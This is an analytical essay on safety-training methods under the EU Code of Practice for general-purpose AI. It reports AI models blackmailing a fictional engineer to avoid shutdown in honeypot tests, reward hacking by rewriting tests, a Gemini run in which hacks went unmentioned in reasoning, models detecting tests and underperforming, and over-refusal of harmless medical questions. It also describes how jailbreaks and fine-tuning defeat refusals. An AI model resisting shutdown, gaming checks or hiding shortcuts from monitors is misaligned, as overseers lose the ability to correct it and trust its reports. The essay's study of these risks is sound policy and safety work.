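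In **preference-based reinforcement learning**, the model writes two or more answers to a request, and people choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The developer usually trains it so that 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))) estimates the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as *r*(A) − *r*(B) grows. The developer then adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If people preferred refusals to dangerous help, the model learns to refuse dangerous requests.

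**Training on written principles.** The developer writes down how the model should behave and has an AI system judge or revise answers against that text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way, and OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" teaches a model to reason about the written policy before it answers. An AI judge is cheaper than human reviewers and can assess far more answers, but the model also learns from the judge's mistakes.

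Training on supervised examples, the simplest of these methods, may produce much of a model's safety-related behaviour. Google DeepMind's informal update *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most of this behaviour in Google's Gemini models to pretraining combined with supervised examples, and little to reinforcement learning.

The Frontier Model Forum says that current safety training, including refusal training, modifies "surface-level behaviors" but leaves the underlying capabilities unchanged. Developers who want to find out what a model can do therefore test a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse. Because the capabilities remain, refusals are also vulnerable to jailbreaking and to fine-tuning attacks, which may need only a few dozen harmful examples.

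Developers can train the model against each new attack they find, but a model trained to refuse many phrasings may also refuse legitimate requests, such as questions about medicine. Developers therefore have to measure both how often the model helps with dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

Refusal training still has advantages over filtering. It doesn't require training a new model from scratch, so the company can use it against a danger discovered late. It also works on subjects where the knowledge is too useful to remove. For example, a model can explain to a medical student how a disease spreads but refuse to help anyone make it spread faster.

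In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, models trained on data with the medical tokens removed learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. Earlier work on toxic language had found a conflict between filtering and refusal training, which could arise because a model that knows nothing about a subject may find it harder to recognise requests it should refuse. If the medical result holds for dangerous subjects, a signatory could use both methods, with filtering as protection in case the refusals fail.

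### Training against deception

Training a model not to deceive people is harder, because a model can deceive without being asked to. Developers can't simply collect bad requests and pair them with refusals, so they often use "honeypots", invented situations that give the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

In such tests in 2025, models from several companies sometimes took drastic actions, such as blackmailing a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. These models included Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family at the time. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude 4's failures largely to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, but in the tests the model worked on its own and used software tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations it fell back on what it had learned about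 AI from its pretraining data.

Researchers trained a Claude model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted temptation in situations much like those in the tests. The average rate of misconduct across three honeypot tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

In another set of examples, which looked much less like the tests, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice based on the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Training on this set worked as well as training on a set of test-like examples 28 times its size, and the resulting model also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct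 rose to 19%.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) investigated why explanations help. The researchers trained two copies of a small model on different documents about the values behind a set of cheese preferences. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical training on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first favoured cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The same examples of behaviour can therefore teach a model different values, depending on the reasons given in documents it was trained on earlier.

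The researchers used the same approach with a document on how an AI should respond to the prospect of being replaced. They taught two openly available models the content of the document, then trained them on short conversations that put its principles into practice. The rate of harmful actions in honeypot tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. A comparison method based on deliberative alignment reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more training data, the comparison method nearly caught up, though the researchers observed this in only one model.

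These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that documents about well-behaved AI made little difference in realistic tests. This may be partly because OpenAI deliberately left out any safety training after the documents, whereas Li and colleagues found that neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the effect of using both. The documents also differed in content, as OpenAI used stories and articles about AI systems making good choices, while Li and colleagues used documents that explained the principles behind those choices.

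A weakness of all this evidence is that a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The same problem affects measurements of honesty. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not have read about the scenario, but they could still have noticed that it looked staged.

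OpenAI acknowledged a related possibility in its own experiment, that documents about AI safety might make a model better at noticing tests without making it more honest. One set of tests it used came from a 2025 study of "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. The method had looked effective on a questionnaire, but the three versions of OpenAI's model did not differ significantly in their average results on these tests and a set of impossible coding tasks, on which a model can succeed only by cheating.

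### When training hides the problem

The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) warns in Measure 7.3 that training on bad behaviour may make that behaviour harder to spot. Anthropic's first remedy for blackmail, which was to train on situations that resembled the honeypots, illustrates this risk. It improved the honeypot results but not the results of a broader automated audit. The researchers called such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect while doing little to reduce it overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models that Anthropic had trained differently.

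A training run at Google shows how a developer can also lose the model's written reasoning as a source of evidence. Developers read this reasoning for signs of "reward hacking", where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model might rewrite a broken program's tests so that they pass, instead of fixing the program.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and the training algorithm rewards both equally. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

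- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the model was cheating about a quarter more often, and silent hacks had roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where Google no longer based the penalty on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which supports the conclusion that the penalty caused the silence. This was one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google gave the result as an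 example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Google penalised bad behaviour in its run, whereas the Code's warning concerns training on examples of it. Both methods train on a source of evidence about the model, which makes that evidence less useful to the developer. A test stops being a good measure of behaviour once the model has practised on it, and written reasoning becomes less informative once its content affects the model's score.

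The run also explains why the drafters included unfaithful reasoning in their example of data to filter. Developers often train new models on text written by earlier models. If a developer reused the reasoning from a run like Google's, the next model could learn from the start to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning. Measure 7.5 also gives less legible reasoning as an example of information that helps the AI Office understand whether mitigations still work.

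A developer can try to improve behaviour without training on the written reasoning. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, models that had learned the principles from documents but seen no examples of reasoning did better than models that had seen such examples but no documents. Not training on the reasoning would leave it available as evidence, though the researchers did not test whether it stayed faithful.

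### Quantitative safety guarantees

The sixth example in Measure 5.1 is "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". This seems to mean a justified numerical limit on how often a model will do something dangerous, such as once in a billion uses.

Ordinary testing can establish an upper limit on a model's failure rate, but a much weaker one. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on a randomly chosen request. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% when *p* is larger than about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. For a service that answers 100 million requests a day, that limit would still allow 100,000 failures daily.

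The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, but an attacker looks for the unusual ones that make the model fail. Trying to break the model is a better test, but if one attack fails, another may still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks could probably extract more than theirs did.

A developer would need a mathematical proof that covers every possible input to go beyond testing. Engineers can sometimes provide one for a narrow system, such as a controller that must keep a temperature below a fixed limit, because they can define failure exactly. Dangerous help with a biological weapon is much harder to define, since the same answer may also help someone develop a vaccine. Even with an exact definition, the proof would have to account for billions of parameters and whatever people do with the model's answers.

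The developers of the largest models do not appear close to offering such a guarantee. The Frontier Model Forum does not include one among the five types of mitigation that its members use or study, and it reports that the field lacks reliable ways to measure how well alignment training has worked. Some developers have begun to use tests of their safeguards to estimate the remaining risk. These estimates may help a company decide whether to release a model, but they are only as reliable as their assumptions about attackers. For now, guarantees are more realistic for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that limits which files the model can change.

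### Methods that the Code does not name

Measure 5.1 does not mention AI systems that help to supervise training, although developers already use them to judge answers against written principles. As models take on work that people find hard to check, such as long computer programs, human reviewers may reward answers that merely look good. Researchers on "scalable oversight" hope to use AI to help people judge such work, on the theory that evaluating an answer is usually easier than producing one. In a method called debate, for example, two models argue opposing positions so that a human judge can see the flaws in each. Such a method would fit the third example on the Code's list when a signatory uses it to change a model's behaviour, and perhaps the eighth, for emerging mitigations, when a signatory uses it to monitor a model.

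Unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a finished model, is also missing from the list. It would let a developer avoid training a new model on filtered data, but Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models were ten times more robust to further training than a model treated with a leading unlearning method. They also describe gradient routing, a newer technique in which developers try to confine certain capabilities to one part of the model from the start of training. Unlearning and gradient routing could both count as emerging mitigations.

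The list also omits adding good material to the training data, since the first example covers only "filtering and cleaning". In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding documents improved the model's choices far more than filtering did. A signatory could still present adding such material as a change to the model's behaviour under the third example.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately incorrect biology, hoping to make dangerous knowledge even harder to restore. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on questions testing dangerous knowledge. They suspected that text resembling biology had helped the models guess.

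## What "appropriate" and "sufficiently robust" require

Every training method on the Code's list has known weaknesses, so signatories need to know how good a safety mitigation has to be. Under Measure 5.1, mitigations must be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The Glossary defines "appropriate" but not "sufficiently robust", and the Code sets no threshold for either.

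### Best practice, the state of the art and beyond

In the Glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a measure as appropriate if it is suitable and necessary to achieve its purpose in assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A signatory may achieve that purpose at any of three levels:

- **Best practice** means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the ones that best assess and mitigate systemic risks at a given time.
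- **The state of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes ...".
- **More innovative methods** go beyond even the state of the art.

The definition sets best practice as the minimum, so a signatory would struggle to defend a method that its competitors have abandoned as inferior. The method must also be suitable for the risk, so best practice is not always enough. If no available method makes the risk acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the signatory from going ahead with the model, however advanced its mitigations are.

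A method is suitable if it helps to achieve the purpose. Refusal training, for example, helps against misuse but does little against deception by the model itself.

The word "necessary" limits the duty. EU lawyers usually take it to mean that no less burdensome measure would work equally well. Suppose that refusal training and an output filter would each make a risk acceptable alone. If the test applied to each method separately, neither would be strictly necessary, even though the company can't drop both. It makes more sense to apply the test to the whole set of mitigations, which also fits the aim of Commitment 5, that the risks from the model as a whole are acceptable.

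For several other tasks, the drafters explicitly demanded more than best practice. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to evaluate their models, to model and estimate risks, and to test their mitigations. Measure 5.1 does not use the term "state-of-the-art" for the mitigations themselves, although the European Commission describes the whole chapter as outlining "concrete state-of-the-art practices". A company could therefore rely on conventional refusal training if that were appropriate for the risk, but it would have to test the training with methods that are at least state-of-the-art.

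### Whether refusal training is best practice

The Frontier Model Forum already treated refusal training as an ordinary part of safety training when the Code came out. But even if every provider uses a method, it is best practice only if they also accept it as one of the methods that work best. A company may train its model to refuse for other reasons, such as because it is cheap or prevents embarrassing answers.

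The Forum's members usually combine several kinds of mitigation, so the most plausible best practice against misuse is to use refusal training together with other measures, such as monitoring or access limits. A company that used only refusal training could not easily claim to follow best practice, even though refusal training is the most familiar method on the list.

Data filtering is a better candidate for the state of the art, at least where the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. It is less clear whether the newest variants qualify. Rathi and Radford tested removing individual tokens only on small models, so the method is at the forefront of research but not necessarily of technology that a large developer could use. The Glossary does not specify whether a method has to be at the forefront of both research and technology.

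What counts as best practice or state of the art changes over time without any amendment to the Code. If most large developers adopted token-level filtering and came to regard it as the best protection, it would become best practice and stop being state of the art, which by definition goes beyond best practice.

The Code does not formally require a special reason for leaving out refusal training, although it does for departing from a listed security mitigation. Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of why they chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art measure or more innovative measure if they rely on it to show that they follow the chapter. A company that trains its model to refuse therefore needs a justification too. In practice, a company without refusal training will probably have to explain more, because the AI Office can compare it with competitors that use such training.

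The comparison group consists of all providers of systemic-risk models, including those that have not signed the Code, so Meta's practices count if it provides such a model. In their statement on the final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the Act's computation threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Many of the additional providers might have little experience with dangerous capabilities, and it would be harder to establish which practices such a large group accepts as best.

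Another problem is that the regulated companies help set the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) judged the chapter's measures much more rigorous and comprehensive than the best practices of the time. It cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as biological or cyber terrorism. It also found that almost no provider had defined what level of risk it would accept.

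CSET's assessment dates from July 2025, before the Act's duties applied, and is more about risk management in general than training methods. Still, it shows the danger of relying on industry practice alone. If every provider tests its models' refusals poorly, poor testing could pass as best practice. The requirement to test mitigations with state-of-the-art techniques reduces this danger, because signatories must look beyond what their competitors do.

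### How the recitals affect the standard

The chapter's recitals give some guidance on the level of practice a signatory needs. In EU legislation, recitals explain the purpose of the binding provisions and help people interpret them, but they cannot create separate duties or override those provisions. The Code is not legislation, but it has a similar division, with signatories "recognising" certain principles in the recitals and stating what they "will" do in the Measures. A company therefore can't breach the Code by departing from a recital alone, though it would struggle to defend a reading of "appropriate" that contradicts a principle it has recognised.

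In Recital (a), the most demanding recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. If this applied strictly to every mitigation, best practice would almost never be enough, because hardly any mitigation, and certainly not refusal training, conclusively rules out a risk. That reading would conflict with the Glossary, which allows best practice, and with Commitment 5, which requires only that risk be acceptable.

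The word "often" avoids a direct conflict, since it leaves room for cases where best practice is enough. The exception also makes more sense for assessing risks than for mitigating them. If a model fails basic virology questions, that simple test may rule out the risk that it helps people make a virus, without an elaborate study with human participants. If a model does have dangerous abilities, recital (a) creates an expectation that the company will go beyond ordinary refusal training. The company could rebut that expectation only with good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

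Recital (c) provides that mitigation should be proportionate to the risk. A company may therefore have to do less if its model is barely more capable than older ones, and more if the risk is greater. For example, a model that could guide a beginner through making a pathogen needs stronger mitigations than one that repeats textbook biology.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a paper in the repository of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the general problem as managing risk without compromising innovation and technical progress. Recital (c) measures proportionality against the risk and does not mention the company's costs, though a separate recital allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways. A large developer therefore cannot rely on recital (c) to reject data filtering as too expensive when the risk is serious and nothing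 else would reduce it enough. Cost matters more when a cheaper method would work equally well, because the expensive one is then not "necessary".

Recital (f), which welcomes more efficient alternatives, is the most useful recital for a company that wants to omit a common training method. The company must be able to "demonstrate" equal or better safety, so a plausible argument is not enough. If it replaced refusal training with an external filter, for example, it could measure how often attackers obtain dangerous help from the filtered service and from a similar model trained to refuse. Without some such comparison, it could not show that the filter was at least as safe.

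The same recital also encourages methods that reduce a risk precisely, for example by reducing biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. By this criterion, training that makes a model refuse medical students' questions is less advanced than training that makes it refuse only dangerous requests. The recital acknowledges that such precision takes more technical effort, and it does not make precision a condition of compliance.

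The purposive interpretation in recital (i) matters most when the text is unclear. If a signatory and the AI Office disagree about whether best practice is enough for a dangerous model, recital (i) favours the reading that reduces the risk more effectively. The AI Office could settle some of these disagreements in advance through guidance or its reviews of the Code, which the European Commission says will take place at least every two years.

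### Whether Article 55 is stricter than the Code

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, without limiting the duty to appropriate measures. A strict reader could conclude that providers must reduce every systemic risk as far as they can, even one that is already acceptable. A lenient reader could reply that mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and that the Article does not specify by how much.

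The Code requires signatories to reduce risks until they are acceptable. This fits the Act as a whole better than requiring them to reduce every risk to the technical minimum or accepting any reduction, however small. The stricter duty seems unlikely because the drafters based recital (c) on Article 56(2)(d) of the Act, which requires proportionate measures. The more lenient one would let a company release a very dangerous model after a trivial improvement, which would defeat the purpose of the duty.

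The Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) introduced the first scholarly commentary devoted to the Act's rules on general-purpose models, starting with the chapter that contains Article 55. The commentary's contributors set out the strongest arguments on each side where the law is ambiguous, and say so when they favour one interpretation. Christoph Winter, its general editor, said that many of the most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

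This approach leaves open whether the Commentary as a whole supports a stricter reading of Article 55 than the Code's. Signatories bear some of the resulting uncertainty because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could satisfy a reasonable reading of "appropriate" and still find that the Commission interprets the Article more strictly.

### Robustness under attack

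Robustness is the only quality that Measure 5.1 expressly includes in "appropriate". How much robustness is sufficient depends on the mitigation's purpose. The mitigation must keep the risk acceptable when people try to defeat it.

Whether safety training is sufficiently robust also depends on how the company releases the model. A company that hosts its model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it has no such control over people who download the parameters. The same refusal training could therefore be sufficiently robust in a hosted model but not in a downloadable one.

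Even for a hosted model, a high refusal rate is a poor measure of robustness. If a model refuses 99% of cleverly disguised requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). If the company blocks the attacker after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failure, and blocked attackers can open new accounts. The calculation still shows why a company may need to judge refusal training together with its monitoring.

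For security mitigations, the drafters described the attackers that companies must protect against, including groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Measure 5.1 has no such benchmark. The nearest equivalent is in Appendix 3.2, where signatories undertake to be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people who might misuse it in the relevant risk scenario. A scenario about a lone amateur therefore justifies weaker test attacks than one about a well-funded terrorist group. Signatories develop the scenarios themselves, so they have some influence over how hard the test is, although the scenarios must be appropriate.

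Appendix 3.3 covers the testing of mitigations. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and take three things into account, which for refusal training could work as follows:

1. *The extent to which the mitigation works as planned.* Testers send the model dangerous requests in plain language and count how often it refuses. They can also send harmless requests to find out whether it refuses too much.
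2. *The extent to which anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted it.* Testers try known jailbreaks, invent new ones and, where attackers could do the same, train the model further on harmful examples. The company also has to consider successful attacks outside its own tests.
3. *The probability that its effectiveness will change.* New jailbreaks may appear after release, or an update that makes the model better at chemistry may also weaken its refusals.

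The more a company relies on a mitigation, the more thorough the tests must be. If a model lacks the capability to help with biological weapons, its refusals hardly affect whether the risk is acceptable, so light testing may be enough. If the model could give substantial help and the company considers the risk acceptable only because the model refuses, the company needs to test those refusals extensively.

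This rule also affects the choice between training methods. A company that relies on data filtering has to test whether the model lacks the knowledge and whether an attacker could restore it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models. If the company relies on refusals, it has to show that users can't get around them, which is difficult because users may invent attacks that the testers did not think of.

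Adversarial pressure can include more than jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. When the risk is loss of control, the pressure may come from the model itself. The Glossary's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and signatories have to use techniques that minimise this risk. A company that has trained its model to be honest therefore can't rely only on tests the model might recognise. The Code is less specific about this kind of testing than about jailbreaks, probably because researchers have fewer established methods for it.

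The Appendix does not set a success rate at which a mitigation becomes sufficiently robust. Each signatory must work that out from its own criteria for acceptable risk and the safety margin it adds to them.

### Testing models without their refusals

To decide how much depends on refusals, a company needs to know what its model could do without them. A model that declines every question about pathogens may appear to know nothing about them. The Code of Practice warns in Appendix 3.4 that refusals can lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates", and requires signatories to give evaluation teams enough engineering support to find and fix such problems.

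Under the same Appendix, evaluators should have access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version, "if it exists". Under Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations. This duty does not apply if the model counts as no riskier than one that has already been through the process or came out before the Code.

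Evaluators can measure the effect of the safety training by comparing the helpful-only version with the released version. If testers complete 60 of 100 steps in a dangerous procedure with the helpful-only version but five with the released version, the difference shows how much the company relies on its safeguards. The more it relies on them, the more thoroughly it must test them. Under Measure 7.3, signatories also report how the risks with mitigations in place compare with the risks when testers draw out the model's full capabilities.

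A helpful-only version is dangerous because an employee could misuse it or a thief could steal it. The Glossary addresses this by having signatories assess and mitigate risk for a model's versions together, including those with few or no mitigations. A company therefore can't exclude its helpful-only version from the assessment on the grounds that customers never use it. Appendix 3.4 also requires security measures that reflect the additional risk of giving evaluators access to such a version.

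These rules suggest that the drafters expected most developers to train their models to refuse and to be able to provide a version without that training. The words "if it exists" show that they did not require this. A helpful-only version may not exist if a developer mixed refusal examples into training from the start. If a developer never trained its model to refuse, the released model may already be the version with the fewest mitigations.

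If a company filters its training data, even a helpful-only version of the model would lack the removed knowledge. To measure the filter's effect directly, the company would need to train a second model on unfiltered data, which could be very expensive for the largest models. The Code does not expressly require this. Comparing two smaller models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, could provide some evidence, but the result might not hold for the full-sized model.

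A company without a helpful-only version still has to find out what its model can do. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out a model's capabilities, such as further training. The company may therefore have to train a copy of its model to stop refusing requests, much as an attacker would.

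## When a signatory may choose, combine or omit training methods

Measure 5.1 lets a signatory choose its methods, but under Commitment 4 it may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It may leave out refusal training or data filtering if it can reach that determination by other means, but it may not proceed without the determination, even if it has used every method listed in Measure 5.1.

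### How a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable

The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, then describes and justifies them in its Framework, the standing document on how it manages systemic risk. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include systemic risk tiers. A company's tiers for biological weapons might start with a model that helps a trained biologist work faster and end with one that guides a beginner through the whole process. At least one tier must be above the level the company's model has already reached.

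The signatory also explains how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this ensures that these risks are acceptable. A model that reaches a tier may need stronger mitigations, which the signatory describes in its Framework, but it is not automatically too dangerous to release.

Samwald and colleagues base the tiers mainly on what a model can do, so a model reaches the same tier with or without refusal training. The company can count the refusals only as a mitigation at that tier. Effective data filtering can keep the model below the tier. A company may add propensities or risk estimates to its definition of a tier, in which case training a model to be honest could also affect which tier it reaches.

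When the signatory applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The model may become more capable after the assessment, for example if someone connects it to better tools. The tests may have missed some of its capabilities. Its mitigations may stop working, for example if users find a way around them. The margin must be appropriate for the risk, but the Code doesn't specify its size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which sets out 65 criteria for judging such frameworks, also recommends margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly.

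Under Measure 4.2, if a risk is not acceptable, or will foreseeably soon stop being acceptable, the signatory must act before proceeding. It must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model "as necessary", implement safety or security mitigations, and then reassess the risks. A signatory may therefore restrict a model to make its risks acceptable, and this can sometimes replace training. But the rule also covers development and use, so a company that keeps a dangerous model off the market must still show that it can safely continue developing it or using it internally.

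### Whether mitigation can wait for a finding of unacceptable risk

Two parts of the chapter seem to conflict on when a signatory must mitigate risks. Measure 1.2 describes a full assessment in four steps. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses them, determines whether they are acceptable and, if not, implements mitigations and starts again. Commitment 5 requires appropriate mitigations "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the time before the signatory has found any risk unacceptable.

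The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, follows the first approach and describes mitigations as required if the signatory deems the risks unacceptable. This fits the definition of "appropriate", under which a mitigation has to be necessary. Taken alone, however, this approach would always let a signatory argue that it was too late to filter the data, because the full assessment must be completed before the model is put on the market, and by then pretraining is long over.

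Other provisions make it difficult for a signatory to argue that it learned of a danger too late to filter the training data. Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to assess and mitigate risks continuously, using simpler tests at set points, such as when training has used a certain amount of computation. Under Measure 1.1, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If a company forecasts that its next model will reach a new tier for biological weapons, it can foresee the problem before pretraining begins. Measure 4.2 then requires it to act if the risk will foreseeably soon become unacceptable, though it may still decide against filtering.

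The law also supports early mitigation. Article 55, reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, covers risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model.

The two provisions are compatible if Commitment 5 determines when the duty applies and the risk assessment determines how much the signatory has to do. A signatory whose model would be safe enough without any mitigation doesn't need one at any stage. If the risk is acceptable only because the model refuses dangerous requests, the signatory must keep the refusals or replace them with something that works as well, and can't use the acceptable risk as a reason to drop the training that produced it. Under Measure 7.6, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing a changed version that materially undermines its earlier justification.

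### How the Framework turns a choice into an obligation

Signatories must describe in their Framework, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations they would need "once each systemic risk tier is reached". Measure 1.2 requires them to implement the measures in their Framework. A training method that is optional under Measure 5.1 can therefore become compulsory for a signatory that has committed to it in its Framework.

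Suppose a company's Framework requires both refusal training and output monitoring for any model at its second tier for cyber offence. If the company releases such a model with monitoring alone, it breaches Measure 1.2, even if monitoring alone would have been appropriate and a competitor with a different Framework could lawfully have done the same.

Companies have a reason to be vague, because a promise of "safeguards against serious misuse" leaves them free to switch methods, and the Code requires only a high-level description. But the Framework must be state-of-the-art, and a company has to justify why its criteria keep the risks acceptable, which is hard to do without specifying what the safeguards will achieve. A company could instead leave the method open and promise a result that the AI Office can check, for example that skilled testers with a stated budget will be unable to get dangerous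 help from the model.

Companies can start from a template published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is based mainly on the Code and has separate headings for safety mitigations, security mitigations and how well the mitigations work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, and the mitigations in them range from restricting access to pausing development. The report adds that many of these measures are voluntary, and cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Signing the Code is also voluntary, but a signatory that ignores its own Framework breaks an undertaking that the AI Office monitors.

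### What it takes to change the Framework

A signatory can change its Framework without the AI Office's permission, but it must get any approvals its own governance procedures require. It must also record the date, a version number, and how and why it made the change. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text.

CSET considered it critical that companies define their tiers in advance, so that they can't adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. The Code requires a company to have an approved Framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but Measure 1.3, which covers updates, has no waiting period. A company could apparently loosen a tier a few days before a launch, as long as it recorded its reasons, which would make the change visible.

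The requirements for the new Framework's content are a stronger constraint. The Framework must still be state-of-the-art, with appropriate tiers and a justification for accepting the risks. If a company wrote in its changelog that a competitor had released a similar model without refusal training, that would explain the change but would not show that the risk had fallen. Article 55 also still applies, whatever tiers the company chooses.

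A signatory must review its Framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the signatory isn't following it. One example the Code gives of such grounds is that mitigations have become materially less effective, so a new jailbreak that defeats the refusals of a signatory's models could trigger a review. In the review, the signatory must also list any departures from the Framework, explain them, and make a plan if more are likely.

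### A hosted model with filters but no refusal training

How much freedom these rules leave depends on the model and how the company releases it, as four hypothetical cases illustrate. In the first, a company offers a model only through its own website and programming interface. The model could give substantial help with biological weapons, and the company hasn't trained it to refuse. Instead, separate programs check every request and answer and block the dangerous ones.

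A signatory may use a single training method, because the Code does not require a second. If it has promised in its Framework to use refusal training at the tier the model has reached, however, it has to change the Framework before leaving that training out.

The company then has to show that the filters are robust enough on their own. An attacker might ask for the answer in a code that the filter can't read, or split a dangerous project into dozens of questions that each look harmless. A model trained to refuse might catch some of these requests, particularly if it has access to the whole conversation and the filter checks only one message at a time. Because only the filters make the risk acceptable, the company needs to test them thoroughly against such attacks.

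The company also has to consider people who can use the model without the filters. These may include its own employees, business customers who asked for an unfiltered version, and anyone who steals the parameters. Refusal training would make casual misuse by an employee or customer harder, but it would give little protection against a thief able to train the model further. Without refusal training, the company will find it hard to justify giving anyone unfiltered access unless it vets them and monitors their use.

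Restricting access can completely replace refusal training in this case. The company could offer the model only to established laboratories or close the accounts of people who repeatedly trigger the filters. If the filters turn out to be weaker than expected, the company can withdraw the model within hours. A company that hosts its own model therefore has more freedom to omit training methods than one that publishes the weights.

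### What refusal training would add to the filters

Whether this company can justify leaving out refusal training depends largely on how often the training would stop requests that the filters miss. The following example illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose the company tests both safeguards on the same 100,000 harmful requests. Refusal training alone misses 5,000 of them (5%), and the filters alone miss 2,000 (2%). If the company uses both, a request succeeds only if both miss it.

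If the failures are independent, the filters miss 2% of the requests that get past the refusals, the same share as for all other requests. The combined failure rate is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 0.1%, and 100 requests succeed. In the worst case, every request that gets past the filters also gets past the refusals, and the combined rate is 2%, the same as with the filters alone.

In general, the combined rate is 5% multiplied by the share of refusal-beating requests that also pass the filters.

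| Share of refusal-beating requests that also pass the filters | Combined failure rate | Successful requests out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent failures) | 0.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 500 |
| 20% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 40% (complete overlap) | 2% | 2,000 |

The combined rate could even be below 0.1% if the two safeguards had different weaknesses, but in practice failures are more likely to overlap. A company may train its model and its filters on the same collection of harmful requests, so that both have the same gaps. A request that is cleverly disguised or written in an unusual language may get past both. Attackers also look for requests that get past the whole system.

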